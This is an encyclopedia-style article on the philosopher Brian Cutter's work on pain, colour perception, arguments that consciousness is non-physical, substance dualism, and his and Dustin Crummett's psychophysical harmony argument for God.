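# Brian Cutter: career and work in the philosophy of mind, religion and artificial intelligence

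## Training in Texas and early work on pain, colour and perception, 2011 to 2021

Brian Cutter, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, works on consciousness, perception, metaphysics and the philosophy of religion. Cutter has argued that consciousness is not physical, that the fit between consciousness and behaviour is evidence for God, and that some future AI systems may have souls. Cutter's earliest papers address the narrower questions of why pain hurts and whether tomatoes are really red.

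Cutter received a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2015, held the Bersoff Faculty Fellowship, a one-year research post at New York University's centre for the study of mind and consciousness, and moved to Notre Dame in 2016, according to Notre Dame's staff profile, *Brian Cutter*. Michael Tye supervised the dissertation, *Sensory Experience and the Sensible Qualities* (2015), with Adam Pautz as co-supervisor. Both write on perception, and in the acknowledgements Cutter calls their influence enormous. Cutter was still an assistant professor in about 2017, according to a short biography on the online forum Syndicate, *Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson*. On a personal site, *About me*, Cutter says the research aims to make progress on "perennial metaphysical questions about the mind".

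### Some terms

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2013) gives the examples of seeing something blue, tasting something sweet and feeling a twinge of pain in the foot. Physicalists hold that everything, including consciousness, is physical or wholly grounded in the physical. Property dualists hold that conscious properties are non-physical, though a physical thing such as a brain may have them. Substance dualists go further and hold that a person's mental life depends on an immaterial soul. Cutter's main arguments against physicalism appear in later papers, but his early work already concerns what a physical description of the world leaves out.

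Sensible qualities are the qualities that things appear to have in perception, such as colour, shape and warmth. Representationalists hold that what an experience represents determines what the experience is like. On their account, seeing a lime is like what it is because the experience represents something green and roundish at a certain place. Cutter often calls this view intentionalism. Mostly in later work, Cutter states some conclusions as credences, which are degrees of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. For example, a sensible person's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5.

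### Two papers on pain with Michael Tye

Pain is a difficult case for representationalists because a toothache can seem to be just a feeling, about nothing, whereas it is fairly easy to say what a visual experience represents. In the handbook chapter *Pain and representation* (2017), Cutter traces the view that pain does represent something to David Armstrong and George Pitcher, who held that pain is a form of perception. On the traditional version of this view, a pain represents roughly that there is a disturbance with certain features at a certain place in the body. But a radiologist can represent a fracture in great detail without feeling pain, so representing damage does not seem to be enough for pain.

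Cutter and Tye took on this problem in "Tracking Representationalism and the Painfulness of Pain", published in *Philosophical Issues* in 2011, four years before Cutter's doctorate. Tracking representationalists explain representation in terms of a natural link between an inner state and the feature it responds to, somewhat as a tree's rings carry information about its age. Cutter and Tye proposed that a pain represents tissue damage and also represents it, roughly, as bad for the sufferer to some degree. The second part is meant to explain why pain hurts. It also helps explain why pain motivates action, since a creature whose experience already presents an injury as bad needs no further reasoning before it pulls its hand away. Bennett Helm and David Bain have defended views of the same kind under the name evaluativism.

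On this proposal, someone who explains representation by tracking has to find a property in the body that counts as badness for the creature, and then show that a nervous system could track it. Martinez, in *Tye's new take on pain*, praised the paper for clarifying the debate and pointed readers to a rival strategy, on which unpleasant experiences have imperative content and so are closer to commands ("stop that!") than to reports.

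Jacobson (2013) raised a sharper challenge in *Killing the messenger*. Someone who takes a painkiller for a sprained ankle behaves rationally, even though they know the pill won't heal the ankle. On the representationalist account, the pain represents something bad, the damage, and the pill removes the representation but leaves the damage in place. That looks as irrational as a ruler killing the messenger who brings news of a lost battle. Since taking the painkiller is rational, Jacobson concluded that representationalists have left out the painfulness of pain.

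Cutter and Tye replied in "Pains and Reasons: Why It Is Rational to Kill the Messenger" (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2014). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they defended representationalism without retreating to a weaker version. There is a good case for their position. Jacobson's comparison works only if representationalists must locate a person's reasons for taking a painkiller in the ankle and never in the experience. Representationalism does not require this, since it is an account of what pain consists in. If being in pain consists in sensing damage as bad, then a pill that stops the sensing also stops the pain, and any reason to be free of pain is a reason to take the pill.

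This does not answer the question behind Jacobson's example. A doctor's letter can also represent your ankle as damaged, and the damage as bad, yet reading it does not hurt in the same way. A representationalist can say that only *sensory* representation hurts, but an opponent will ask why. The debate continues in Aydede's *Is Pain Representational?* (2024), which describes representationalism as more or less the dominant view in the philosophy of perception and argues against its strong form.

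### The question of the dissertation

Cutter's dissertation is about which qualities experiences represent and whether anything has those qualities, questions that matter a great deal if experiences get their character from the qualities they represent. He borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between the "Manifest Image", the world as ordinary experience suggests it to be, and the "Scientific Image", the world as modern science describes it. In experience, a tomato appears covered in a vivid red. The scientific description includes its molecular structure, the light it reflects and its power to affect nervous systems, but seems to leave out the red. Cutter wanted to accept both images without weakening either.

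One way to maintain that objects really are red is to identify redness with a scientifically respectable property. Cutter argues against both main versions of this view. Relationists say that being red consists in standing in some relation to perceivers, usually being disposed to give them reddish experiences. Cutter replies that a tomato's redness seems intrinsic to its surface, just as its shape does. He adds that redness seems categorical, meaning that it concerns how the tomato is now, as being triangular would, rather than what it would do in other circumstances, as being fragile would.

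Physicalists about colour identify redness with a physical property, such as a way of reflecting light. Cutter's most developed argument against them starts from the fact that physically varied surfaces can share a shade. On the physicalist view, the shade would then have to be a disjunctive property, that of having one or another of several physical make-ups. Two things that share a shade are alike in virtue of sharing it, but things that share only the property of being one or another of several unrelated things need not be alike at all. Cutter concludes that a shade is not a disjunctive property and that the physicalist identification fails.

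Much of this rests on how colours seem, as Cutter acknowledges. He adopts the principle that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it until you find a good reason against it. Critics have doubted that colours seem any way at all. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert hold that lemons look yellow, but that yellowness does not look like anything. A second worry is that the argument may infer "redness looks non-relational" from "redness does not look relational", which is a different claim. Cutter answers the first worry by allowing that the seeming may be intellectual, something that strikes us on reflection, as it strikes us that nothing can be yellow and blue all over.

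Cutter argued that colours are neither relations to perceivers nor physical properties, but his dissertation still holds that things are coloured. One of its reasons assumes that to have a greenish experience is to be aware of greenness. If greenness exists nowhere in the universe, then no cause or flow of information has ever connected anybody to it, and it is a mystery how anyone can be aware of it. If limes really are green, there is at least the start of an explanation.

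To explain how irreducible colours fit into a physical world, Cutter adapts an idea from Bertrand Russell and Arthur Eddington, that physics describes what matter does, its causal and mathematical structure, but not what matter is like in itself. On Cutter's proposal, "Secondary Quality Russellian Monism", colours, sounds, flavours and the like are grounded at least partly in matter's intrinsic nature. Cutter published the theory in 2018 as "Paradise Regained". The title is a reply to a fable by David Chalmers, in which objects in the Garden of Eden had colours exactly as we see them and lost them at the Fall.

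### Colour and shape, and one disputed chip

Since the seventeenth century many philosophers have divided sensible qualities into those in the world, such as shape, and those that depend on the mind, such as colour. In *Color and Shape* (2016) Cutter argued against this division from the intuition that nothing could have a colour without having a shape, or at least a location. If colour is only a disposition to produce certain experiences, it is hard to see why an object with no size could not have that disposition and so be red but shapeless. Cutter argued that to keep the intuition, we should hold either that colour and shape both depend on the mind or that neither does. A defender of the division could reply that the intuition reflects only our inability to picture a shapeless red thing. Cutter did not choose between the two options in the paper, but believed at the time that colour and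 shape are both objective, and in a 2017 paper defended the reality of shape as we see it against Chalmers's argument from special relativity.

A realist about colour must also account for the fact that people see colours differently. In *Unknowable Color Facts*, published in *Mind* in 2021, Cutter imagines two people, Norma and Norm, looking at a standard colour chip. To Norma it looks unique green, a green with no trace of yellow or blue. To Norm it looks yellowish green. Both pass the usual tests of colour vision, and the lighting is normal. If both see the chip correctly, it seems to be two incompatible colours at once. If neither does, it is hard to avoid concluding that nothing is coloured. The remaining possibility is that one of them is right and the other wrong, but nobody can tell which.

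Philosophers such as C. L. Hardin count that last consequence against the view, because if there is a fact about which things are unique green, there ought to be some way of finding it out. Cutter replies that nearly everyone must accept some colour facts that we cannot discover. For example, some theorists treat colour as a disposition to cause experiences and say that both viewers are right, because the chip is unique green *for Norma* and yellowish *for Norm*. On this theory, whether a petal is coloured for an ant depends on whether ants have experiences, and Cutter does not think we can find out. Insects learn to avoid harmful stimuli, and when researchers inject them with morphine, they behave as if it dulled pain. Yet they do not protect injured body parts, and they have nothing like a mammal's neocortex. Even a complete physical description of an ant would not entail an answer.

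A fact counts as "unknowable" here if learning it would take a revolutionary breakthrough, such as a finished theory of consciousness. Knowing the same fact under a scientific description that leaves out colour words does not count as knowing it in this sense. An opponent might object that ignorance about an ant's experience is just the old problem of other minds, while ignorance about the colour of a chip in your hand is bizarre. Cutter replies that the two have similar sources, since a physical description entails neither the chip's exact colour nor the ant's experience. This removes an objection to the view that one viewer is right, but gives no positive reason to believe that view. Cutter says the argument does not apply to the position that nothing is coloured.

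### Mirror Earth

Space had been the safe part of the picture. In *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*, which came out in *Noûs* in 2020, Cutter found trouble there too. Imagine a planet that is an exact mirror image of Earth, where hearts are on the right and screws tighten anticlockwise. It has a mirror-image version of you, whom Cutter calls Twin. You look at a black screen and see a flash on the left. Twin sees a flash on the right. Four claims about this case look plausible:

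- Twin's experience is exactly like yours.
- Either both experiences are accurate or neither is.
- Yours is accurate.
- Any experience exactly like yours is accurate only if there is a flash on the perceiver's left.

The claims cannot all be true. If Twin's experience is just like yours, it is accurate only if Twin's flash is on the left, but the flash is on the right. So Twin's experience is inaccurate, and by the second claim yours is too, which contradicts the third.

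Cutter defends the opening claim with a geometrical argument, against most people's first instinct that Twin's experience is flipped. Sliding the letters b and d around on a page cannot make them coincide, but they match if you lift one off the page and turn it over. A left and a right hand would match in the same way if something could turn one of them through a fourth dimension, or carry it around a suitably twisted three-dimensional space, the analogue of a Möbius strip. Moving and turning an object does not change how it is in itself, so left and right hands differ only in their relations to other things. It follows that you and Twin are physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings, and it would be odd if your experiences differed.

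Cutter thinks the argument also applies to dualists, even though they deny that physical facts guarantee facts about experience. They still accept laws linking brains to experiences, and such laws should apply in the same way to you and Twin. Some particles, such as those in decaying cobalt-60, behave differently from their mirror images. Cutter therefore uses a Twin who is only approximately your mirror image, and assumes that microscopic differences of this sort do not change what an experience is like.

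Another response, which Chalmers has suggested, is that seeing a flash on the left feels no different from seeing one on the right, apart from memories, associations and dispositions to act. Cutter finds this incredible, and reports that a clear majority of the philosophers of mind consulted agreed. That is thin support, though it is hard to know what better evidence there could be about a bare report of introspection. Cutter also rejects the idea that the difference lies in how near the flash looks to, for example, your writing hand, because you would still notice the difference if you held your body as symmetrically as possible.

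Cutter concludes that either representationalism is false, or the spatial properties that experience presents are mind-dependent or illusory. The second option has two versions. In one, inspired by Sydney Shoemaker, the "leftness" you see is only the flash's disposition to give you a leftish experience. In the other, nothing has the leftness you see, although the word "left" still picks out an ordinary physical relation and "here is my left hand" is still true. Cutter has a "very tentative" preference for the latter, but concedes that it makes experience less like a window and more like a virtual-reality headset.

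Yen-Tung Lee (2024), whose paper cites Cutter according to PhilArchive, has since resisted this kind of conclusion. Lee argues, first for colour and then for space, that different properties can reliably produce the same appearance in different circumstances without anyone misperceiving. If so, you and Twin might both be seeing correctly, but anyone who says this still has to explain what your matching experiences have in common.

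### Did Cutter change position?

In *Perceptual illusionism*, Cutter (2021) argues that a broad set of philosophical and scientific considerations suggests that perceptual error extends to the full range of sensible qualities. On this view, perception presents objects as having certain qualities and standing in certain relations, but nothing around the perceiver has those qualities or stands in those relations.

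In 2018 Cutter argued in "Paradise Regained" that external objects really have the sensible qualities, but in 2021 he defended the opposite view. Some of his earlier arguments nevertheless help the later view. If redness were just a way of reflecting light, tomatoes would obviously have it, and illusionism about colour would fail. Cutter's earlier case against reducing colour to anything physical therefore removes an obstacle to the new view. His demand that colour and shape be treated alike also helps, once shape is in doubt.

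Cutter comes closest to admitting a change of view in the Mirror Earth paper, acknowledging having defended both representationalism and the objectivity of space in earlier work, saying that one of them must be false, and confessing to being "not entirely comfortable with this conclusion". Cutter also came to give less weight to an argument from the dissertation. In 2015 Cutter considered it an intractable mystery how we could be aware of qualities that nothing has. By 2020 Cutter regarded this as an important challenge but far from decisive, since people believe in unicorns and nobody yet understands well how mental representation works. However, Cutter did not withdraw the 2018 account of colour in that paper or explain what might lead from it to a general illusionism, and any suggested motive would be guesswork.

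Cutter's later work has stayed closer to the 2021 position. In 2022 Cutter critically examined "anti-modernism", a rival to the modern view that colour resides only in consciousness, and one that clearly resembles "Paradise Regained". Two years later, commenting on a book by Pautz, Cutter asked what follows if the spatial properties we experience belong to nothing outside the mind. One possible consequence concerns sense data, the inner objects that some philosophers think we are directly aware of when we perceive. The usual objection is that nothing in the brain is shaped like the tomato you see, but this objection is weaker if the tomato is not shaped that way either. Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, takes Cutter to be asking what is wrong with a "neural" version of the sense-datum theory.

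## Arguments that consciousness is not physical, 2017 to 2026

In his papers on colour, Cutter asked what a physical description of an object such as a tomato leaves out. In another group of papers, beginning in 2017, he argues that a physical description of a person leaves out consciousness. The best-known arguments for this view use zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experiences. Cutter agrees that consciousness is not physical, but he thinks philosophers have given these arguments too much attention and has looked for others.

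### The modal argument

Let P be all the physical truths about our world taken together, down to the position of the last electron. The standard modal argument, so called because it concerns what is possible and necessary, runs as follows:

1. P could have been true without there being any consciousness.
2. If physicalism is true, P guarantees every positive truth about our world.
3. It is a positive truth that consciousness exists.
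4. So physicalism is false.

In *The Modal Argument Improved*, which appeared in *Analysis* in 2020, Cutter changes the opening premise:

1. Necessarily, if P is a complete description of reality, there is no consciousness.
2. If physicalism is true, P is a complete description of reality.
3. Consciousness exists.
4. So physicalism is false.

P is complete, in the sense Cutter mostly uses, if it guarantees every positive truth. The new premise is appealing because if we take any description of how particles and fields are spread through space and time, and add that there is nothing else, it seems to follow that nobody is conscious.

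Anyone who accepts the old premise has to accept the new one. Suppose P could be true without consciousness, and take any possible world in which P is complete. If that world contained consciousness, P would guarantee consciousness, which contradicts the supposition. So no possible world in which P is complete contains consciousness.

The advantage of the change is that someone can accept the new premise without accepting the old one. A theist might think that God exists necessarily and would never make a universe of unfeeling matter, since it would be "a kind of cosmic farce". On this view P could not be true without consciousness, even though consciousness is not physical. A dualist might think that conscious decisions make certain electrons in the brain swerve, and that those swerves could not happen without a cause. Without consciousness the swerves would have no cause, so P could not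 be true. Neither person can use the standard argument, but both can use Cutter's, and so can some idealists and Russellian monists. Cutter accepts the new premise and is agnostic about the old one. He compares this position to that of someone who is sure that a purely geometrical description of the world would leave out colour, but who suspects, as Berkeley did, that nothing can have a size without having a colour.

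A physicalist would reject the first premise of either argument, because they hold that P is complete and that we are conscious. Cutter does not try to talk physicalists out of this, because his aim in the paper is to compare the two arguments. Someone who denies his premise is only saying that a world with our physics could be both wholly physical and conscious, and a physicalist may reasonably feel that the premise just denies physicalism. The improvement matters more to people who already doubt physicalism but don't want to take a stand on God or uncaused events.

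### The inconceivability argument

The zombie argument supplies a reason for the standard premise. We can conceive of zombies, what we can conceive of (in the right way) is possible, and if zombies are possible then physicalism is false. Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, published in *Ergo* in 2022, says that he never found this "entirely convincing". His own resistance to physicalism comes from something he cannot conceive, namely a vivid experience of pink that consists in nothing more than the motions of colourless, insentient atoms:

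1. It is inconceivable that an experience exists wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If that is inconceivable, it is false.
3. If no experience exists wholly in virtue of physical facts, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Wholly in virtue of" refers to what something consists in, not what causes it. A traffic jam exists wholly in virtue of the fact that cars are slowing down and stopping for miles, because that is all a traffic jam is. A claim is "inconceivable" if even an ideal reasoner, with unlimited memory and every relevant concept, could not form a coherent picture of a situation in which it is true.

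Cutter supports the first premise with comparisons. We can easily conceive of cars making up a traffic jam, but not of a traffic jam that exists wholly in virtue of a bearded man saying "abra kadabra". We can imagine his words causing a jam, but not *being* one. Nor can we conceive of a lump being pink, or having an experience of pink, wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter then adds to the sphere step by step. He allows its parts any arrangement, lets the arrangement change over time, lets earlier states cause later ones, and gives the whole any mathematical structure. He thinks none of these steps makes the experience any easier to account for. If physics describes only structure and how it changes, there are no further physical features to add.

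A physicalist can object that a brain is far more complicated than a sphere, and that our failure to see how a brain could constitute an experience may reflect our own limits. Cutter replies that the problem with the pink lump has nothing to do with complexity, and that the problem with the brain seems to be the same. He concedes that this reasoning "falls well short of conclusively establishing" the premise.

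Cutter's argument avoids a difficulty that Jonathan Schaffer has raised for the zombie argument. On the usual view of sets, if Confucius exists, there must be a set whose only member is Confucius. Yet we can conceive of a world that contains Confucius and no sets, so some things are conceivable but impossible. Zombies may be among them, if physical facts make experiences exist with absolute necessity. To raise a similar difficulty for Cutter's argument, Schaffer would need a truth that no possible mind could conceive. The set example does not provide one, since we can conceive of Confucius's existence making the set exist.

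A physicalist has most room to dispute the second premise. Cutter derives it from two principles. The first is that every physical truth is conceivable. The second is that if we can conceive of A and B together, and B holds wholly in virtue of A, then we can also conceive of B holding wholly in virtue of A. A counterexample to this second principle would be a fact that holds wholly because three pebbles are the same distance from one another, though no mind could conceive of it holding for that reason. Cutter knows of no plausible counterexample outside consciousness, and says that making an exception for consciousness alone would be special pleading.

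Physicalists have a reason to make the exception, however. Many hold that our concepts of experience are peculiar, which explains why the link between brain and experience looks so puzzling even if the two are the same thing. Cutter answers that they designed this account to explain why we can conceive of too much, such as zombies, but here they need to explain why we can conceive of too little. He adds that explaining why we find something inconceivable does not make it true. There is presumably a psychological explanation of why we can't conceive of a surface that is red and green all over, and we still conclude that there are no such surfaces. That seems right, but inconceivability is still evidence that other evidence could outweigh, and someone impressed by how closely experience depends on the brain may think that this dependence outweighs it.

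### Russellian monism and phenomenalism

Cutter says that the inconceivability argument does not threaten Russellian monism, the view that consciousness rests on the intrinsic nature of matter, which physics does not describe. He had used the same idea to account for colour in "Paradise Regained". But in "Against the Middle Ground: Why Russellian Monism is Unstable", published in *Analytic Philosophy* in 2019, he argued against the monist's attempt to hold a position between physicalism and dualism.

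Russellian monists usually agree that the truths of physics do not entail the truths about experience. Nobody has checked the truths of physics one by one, so this belief needs general support. According to Cutter, that support must have two parts: that all physical truths are of a certain type, and that truths of that type never entail truths about experience. If the type is "truths that are not about experience", it also includes truths about the hidden nature of matter, unless that nature is itself experiential, and the monist is no better off than the physicalist. A monist can choose a narrower type, truths about structure, as Cutter himself did in 2022, but must then explain why non-experiential hidden natures can produce experience when structure cannot.

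Phenomenalism is another way to avoid both physicalism and dualism. It builds the physical world out of experience. Pelczar (2019), in *Defending Phenomenalism*, holds that physical things are "a certain kind of possibility for experience". On this view, for a table to be in the next room is, roughly, for certain table-like experiences to be available. Cutter's "Against phenomenalism" (2025) is a commentary on Pelczar's later book about phenomenalism and contains four objections, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Pelczar maintains that physical things are possibilities for experience even if some further reality underlies those possibilities. Cutter disputes this, and the underlying reality does seem to be a better candidate for the table. Cutter also argues that phenomenalists cannot make room for some unobservable things that we have good scientific reason to believe in. To answer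 this, a phenomenalist would have to show that each of those things makes some difference to the experiences people could have.

### Three arguments from colour

Many philosophers trace the modern mind-body problem to Galileo's century, when scientists took colour out of the physical world and left it in the mind. If that is where the trouble began, one might hope to ease it by putting colours back. That is the anti-modernism that Cutter examined in "The mind-body problem and the color-body problem" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2022). In *Three Roads from Sensory Awareness to Dualism*, a commentary on a book by Neil Mehta, he argues that physicalism is in trouble wherever the colours are:

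1. If things are coloured, physicalism is false.
2. If nothing is coloured, physicalists have no plausible account of how we are aware of colours, so physicalism is false.
3. So physicalism is false.

The first premise relies on Cutter's earlier case against identifying colours with physical properties, and a physicalist who thinks that redness is a way of reflecting light will reject it. Cutter supports the other premise by saying that the only half-plausible physicalist accounts explain awareness of a property by some physical link to things that have it. He allows that we might be aware of one shade of blue that nothing has, just as a thermometer's dial can have settings for temperatures below absolute zero because the rest of the dial responds to real temperatures. But if nothing has any colour, there is no such link to make us aware of colours at all. In his dissertation Cutter treated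 this difficulty as a reason to believe that limes are green, whereas here he uses it against physicalism.

The next argument grants the physicalist that objects are coloured, and turns on a person who hallucinates something yellow:

1. Anyone whose visual experience is exactly like this person's is aware of yellow.
2. What an experience is like now does not consist even partly in events of the distant past.
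3. If physicalism is true, being aware of yellow does consist partly in such events.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise reflects how physicalists usually explain hallucination. Nothing yellow is present, so they appeal to history, such as the fact that the person's visual system evolved to detect yellow things. Physicalists such as Michael Tye and Fred Dretske reject the second premise, and others such as Ned Block and David Papineau reject the first. Cutter finds the second premise "about as obvious as anything in philosophy", and admits that he can only appeal to intuition here. The commentary does not discuss his 2011 paper on pain with Tye, which used a tracking theory. A physicalist could answer the argument with a theory of awareness that does not depend on history, though Pautz has argued that finding one would be very difficult.

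Cutter's remaining argument starts from the claim that awareness of a colour gives us insight into that colour. Someone who sees scarlet, mango orange and lime green can learn, by thinking about them, that scarlet is more like the orange than the green. A state that merely responds to scarlet things, as a light meter might, gives no insight into what scarlet is. Cutter concludes that awareness is not a physical relation of this kind. A physicalist can reply that the insight comes from how the brain compares its own states, but then has to explain why the results are true of the colours.

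Cutter thinks these arguments fit a pattern, which he calls "the real case against physicalism". When philosophers develop natural theories of perception, free action or thought, without straining to keep them consistent with physicalism, those theories very often conflict with it.

### Too many people in one chair

The most unusual of Cutter's arguments begins with the edges of your body. You have loose hairs, skin cells about to flake off and oxygen atoms halfway into your blood, and it is unclear whether they are parts of you. For each doubtful atom there are human-shaped collections of atoms that include it and others that leave it out. Forty doubtful atoms are enough for over a trillion such collections. If each collection makes up an object, your chair holds a cloud of overlapping, almost identical human bodies. Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, calls them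 "person-candidates" and argues:

1. There is exactly one conscious being in your chair, namely you.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one candidate is conscious.
3. If physicalism is true and at least one candidate is conscious, then many are.
4. So physicalism is false.

Peter Unger, Dean Zimmerman and Jonathan Simon have defended closely related arguments. In June 2026 PhilPeople still listed both Cutter's paper and *Three Roads* as forthcoming.

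The second premise holds because you are conscious, and if physicalism is true there seems to be nothing for you to be except one of the candidates. The third rests on how little the candidates differ physically. If physicalism is true, any difference in consciousness between them has to consist in one of these tiny differences. One extra atom can *cause* an enormous change, as one more straw can break a camel's back. But the difference between a healthy camel and a camel with a broken back could not *consist* in one atom, and Cutter thinks that the difference between agony and feeling nothing could not either.

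Many physicalists would reply that exactly one candidate is conscious but that it is vague which one, just as it is vague where a cloud ends. If vagueness means that there is no fact of the matter, then for every candidate there is no fact about whether it has rich experiences like yours or none at all. Cutter cannot accept this conclusion, or the same conclusion about an AI that behaves as if it were in great pain. Timothy Williamson instead holds that vague words have sharp boundaries, and that we cannot know where they are partly because slight changes in how people speak would move them. On that theory, people who spoke very slightly differently would have used "conscious" for a property they lacked, which Cutter also finds hard to believe.

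A physicalist could reject the first premise, accepting that each person contains many conscious subjects but arguing that this makes no difference to daily life. Cutter replies that it makes a moral difference. Large people have far more atoms that are neither clearly part of them nor clearly separate, so they contain vastly more candidate subjects. Relieving a large person's headache would therefore relieve many more sufferers than relieving an equally bad headache in a small person, yet hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to treat the large person first. The many-subjects argument depends throughout on the moral importance of consciousness, and Cutter had written about what that importance implies about the nature of consciousness in a 2017 paper in *Philosophical Perspectives*.

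Cutter thinks that very basic moral beliefs can count as evidence in philosophy, though it may seem backwards to draw conclusions about what exists from beliefs about what we ought to do. He agrees that we should not conclude, for example, that recycling helps the environment just because we would otherwise have no duty to recycle.

Morality also matters in a version of the argument about brains. A physicalist should accept that a brain in a vat, suitably stimulated, would be conscious. Your brain could be intrinsically just like that one, so it seems that your brain is conscious as well as you. Ted Sider has replied that "conscious" works like "house". All of a house except one window would be a house if it stood alone, but it isn't a second house while it is part of a bigger one. Cutter calls this reply "a wretched subterfuge", a phrase he borrows from Kant. If your brain is just like something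 in agony, he argues, it is "cold comfort" to the brain that the word "agony" does not apply to it. No comparable problem arises for houses or tables, because nothing can be good or bad for them. Another version concerns your body. Cutter argues that your body is not the same thing as you, because it will outlast you as a corpse, even though it now shares all your matter.

Dualists can suppose that the laws of nature prevent there from being too many conscious subjects. A substance dualist can say that the laws link all the candidates to a single soul. A property dualist can say that the laws pick one candidate, perhaps at random, to have the experiences. Cutter admits that this is only a sketch, and that dualism with the wrong laws would also produce too many subjects. A physicalist may object that it is too easy to solve the problem by positing laws that nobody has found.

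Cutter also concedes that physicalists can probably escape the argument by adopting Peter van Inwagen's view that the only physical things are particles without parts and living organisms. On this view, there are no brains to be conscious and no object consisting of all of you except one finger, and one organism with vague edges can replace the cloud. Cutter objects that the view is arbitrary and conflicts with common sense, since it also implies that there are no tables. A physicalist who finds souls stranger than the absence of tables could accept that consequence. Russellian monists face the same choice, because this argument, unlike the inconceivability argument, applies to them too.

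### How far Cutter goes towards the soul

All these arguments, if they succeed, support some form of dualism. They don't show that anyone has a soul, since a property dualist can say that a brain or an animal has the non-physical properties. Cutter, in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, briefly lists five reasons to go further and prefer substance dualism:

- Fundamental properties should belong to fundamental things. If consciousness is fundamental, a soul without parts is a better candidate to have it than a body of trillions of particles.
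- It seems that there must always be a definite answer to whether some future person will be you, even if surgeons replace most of your brain. The presence or absence of your soul would supply one.
- A single soul solves the problem of the many candidates in your chair.
- You see and hear things together, in one experience. A single soul may explain this unity better than many separate neurons do.
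- The laws that connect the physical world to consciousness may be simpler if there are souls.

Cutter cites defenders of each point, including Richard Swinburne on personal identity and William Hasker on unity, but does not argue for any of them at length there. The reason about fundamental properties would not persuade a physicalist, who denies that consciousness is fundamental. A property dualist could reply that souls add a lot to the world, and that simpler laws may not justify the extra entities.

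In print, Cutter is much firmer about dualism in general than about souls. He wrote in 2022 that he is "no physicalist", and in *Three Roads* he calls his arguments for dualism sound. In the many-subjects paper he reports only a "tentative preference" for substance dualism over property dualism, says he does not aim to justify it, and adds that the many-subjects argument does not strongly favour either view. In the AI paper he assumes substance dualism and says it would be unreasonable to rule it out. He also leaves open whether a person is a soul or only has one as a part, and whether the soul thinks or the whole human being thinks by means of it.

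## Philosophy of religion and the argument from psychophysical harmony, 2019 to 2025

Cutter's essay "Down the Labyrinthine Ways" appeared in *Faith and Reason* (Ignatius Press, 2019), a collection in which philosophers explain their conversion or return to the Catholic Church. A reviewer for MercatorNet found their stories strikingly different from one another ("Ten philosophers who discovered faith").

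Cutter's best-known later argument for God supports only theism, the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being created the universe, and does not depend on Catholic teaching. Cutter developed it with Dustin Crummett, a Christian philosopher. Premier Unbelievable, a Christian outlet that hosts debates about religion, describes Crummett as an affiliate instructor at the University of Washington Tacoma. Their paper, *Psychophysical Harmony*, circulated as a preprint before it appeared in *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Religion* in 2025. Unlike Cutter's other work on consciousness, it does not require readers to reject physicalism at the start.

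### Pain, pleasure and luck

Older arguments from consciousness to God, such as Richard Swinburne's, start from the fact that brain states and experiences are connected at all, whereas Cutter and Crummett focus on how convenient the connections are. Psychophysical harmony is the fortunate fit between conscious states and the behaviour, functioning and reports that accompany them. Cutter and Crummett introduce the idea by assuming that dualism is true and that everything a body does has a sufficient physical cause, but they later drop both assumptions.

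When you put your hand on a hot stove, the damage produces a brain state, X, which makes you snatch your hand away, cry out and avoid the stove in future. If dualism is true, a law of nature also links X to the experience of pain. Pain is bad, and it gives you a reason to do what X already makes you do.

Now suppose pain and pleasure swap places. The laws link X to pleasure and the brain state produced by eating chocolate to agony. Nothing physical has changed, so you still snatch your hand away from the burn and call it horrible, though it feels delightful. You also reach for another chocolate, though every bite is agony. Cutter and Crummett call such a life "a pathetic farce", because we would do the opposite of what our experiences give us reason to do.

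This is a failure of *hedonic* harmony. *Epistemic* harmony concerns reasons for belief. When your brain shapes your hand to grasp a ball and makes you say "that's round", you also have an experience of something round, which justifies what you say. Under different laws, you could have had an experience of a triangle or of random static instead. Pautz calls both kinds of harmony "normative harmony".

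*Semantic* harmony is the fit between our experiences and what we say about them. People report that reddish experiences are more like orangish ones than greenish ones. If physical causes are enough to produce this report, people would still make it, falsely, even if every brain state came with the same experience of a buzzing noise. Some of the fit needs no further explanation, because our experiences help determine what our words for them mean. To illustrate the rest, Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One always crunches before it prints "HIGH". The other makes a high-pitched noise before "HIGH" and a loud noise before "LOUD". A mechanism that produces both the sounds and the words would explain why they go together in each machine, but not why the second machine's sounds fit what the words mean.

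### From harmony to God

Cutter and Crummett claim that harmony is far more likely if God exists than if naturalistic atheism is true. On this kind of atheism, nothing orders the universe towards anything valuable. They argue that such an atheist has no reason to expect harmonious laws over the vast number of disharmonious ones. The simplest laws would not be harmonious either, since a single law linking every physical state to the same buzzing sensation would be much simpler than ours. But a good God has reason to want creatures who can learn from their senses and act sensibly on what they feel and want.

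The effect on a person's beliefs depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if God exists divided by its probability if atheism is true:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Cutter and Crummett illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose that before thinking about harmony you consider theism a tenth as probable as atheism, a credence of about 0.09 (1/11). Suppose also that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as if God does not. The new odds are 1/10 × 50 = 5, so you should now think theism five times as probable as atheism, a credence of about 0.83 (5/6). If harmony were only twice as likely given theism, your credence would rise to about 0.17. Someone who began with odds of one in a million would end up with a credence of about 0.00005, even if harmony were 50 times as likely given theism.

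The argument needs a large ratio and a starting credence in theism that is not tiny. Cutter and Crummett call 50 a very conservative estimate of the ratio. Most conceivable laws are disharmonious, but the ratio also depends on how we divide our credence among those laws. On this they say only that a harmonious set of laws does not deserve much more initial credence than a disharmonious set that is equally simple and specific. They support the starting credence by arguing that theism is a fairly simple hypothesis, because it posits a mind with a few natural features, such as knowledge and goodness, each without limit.

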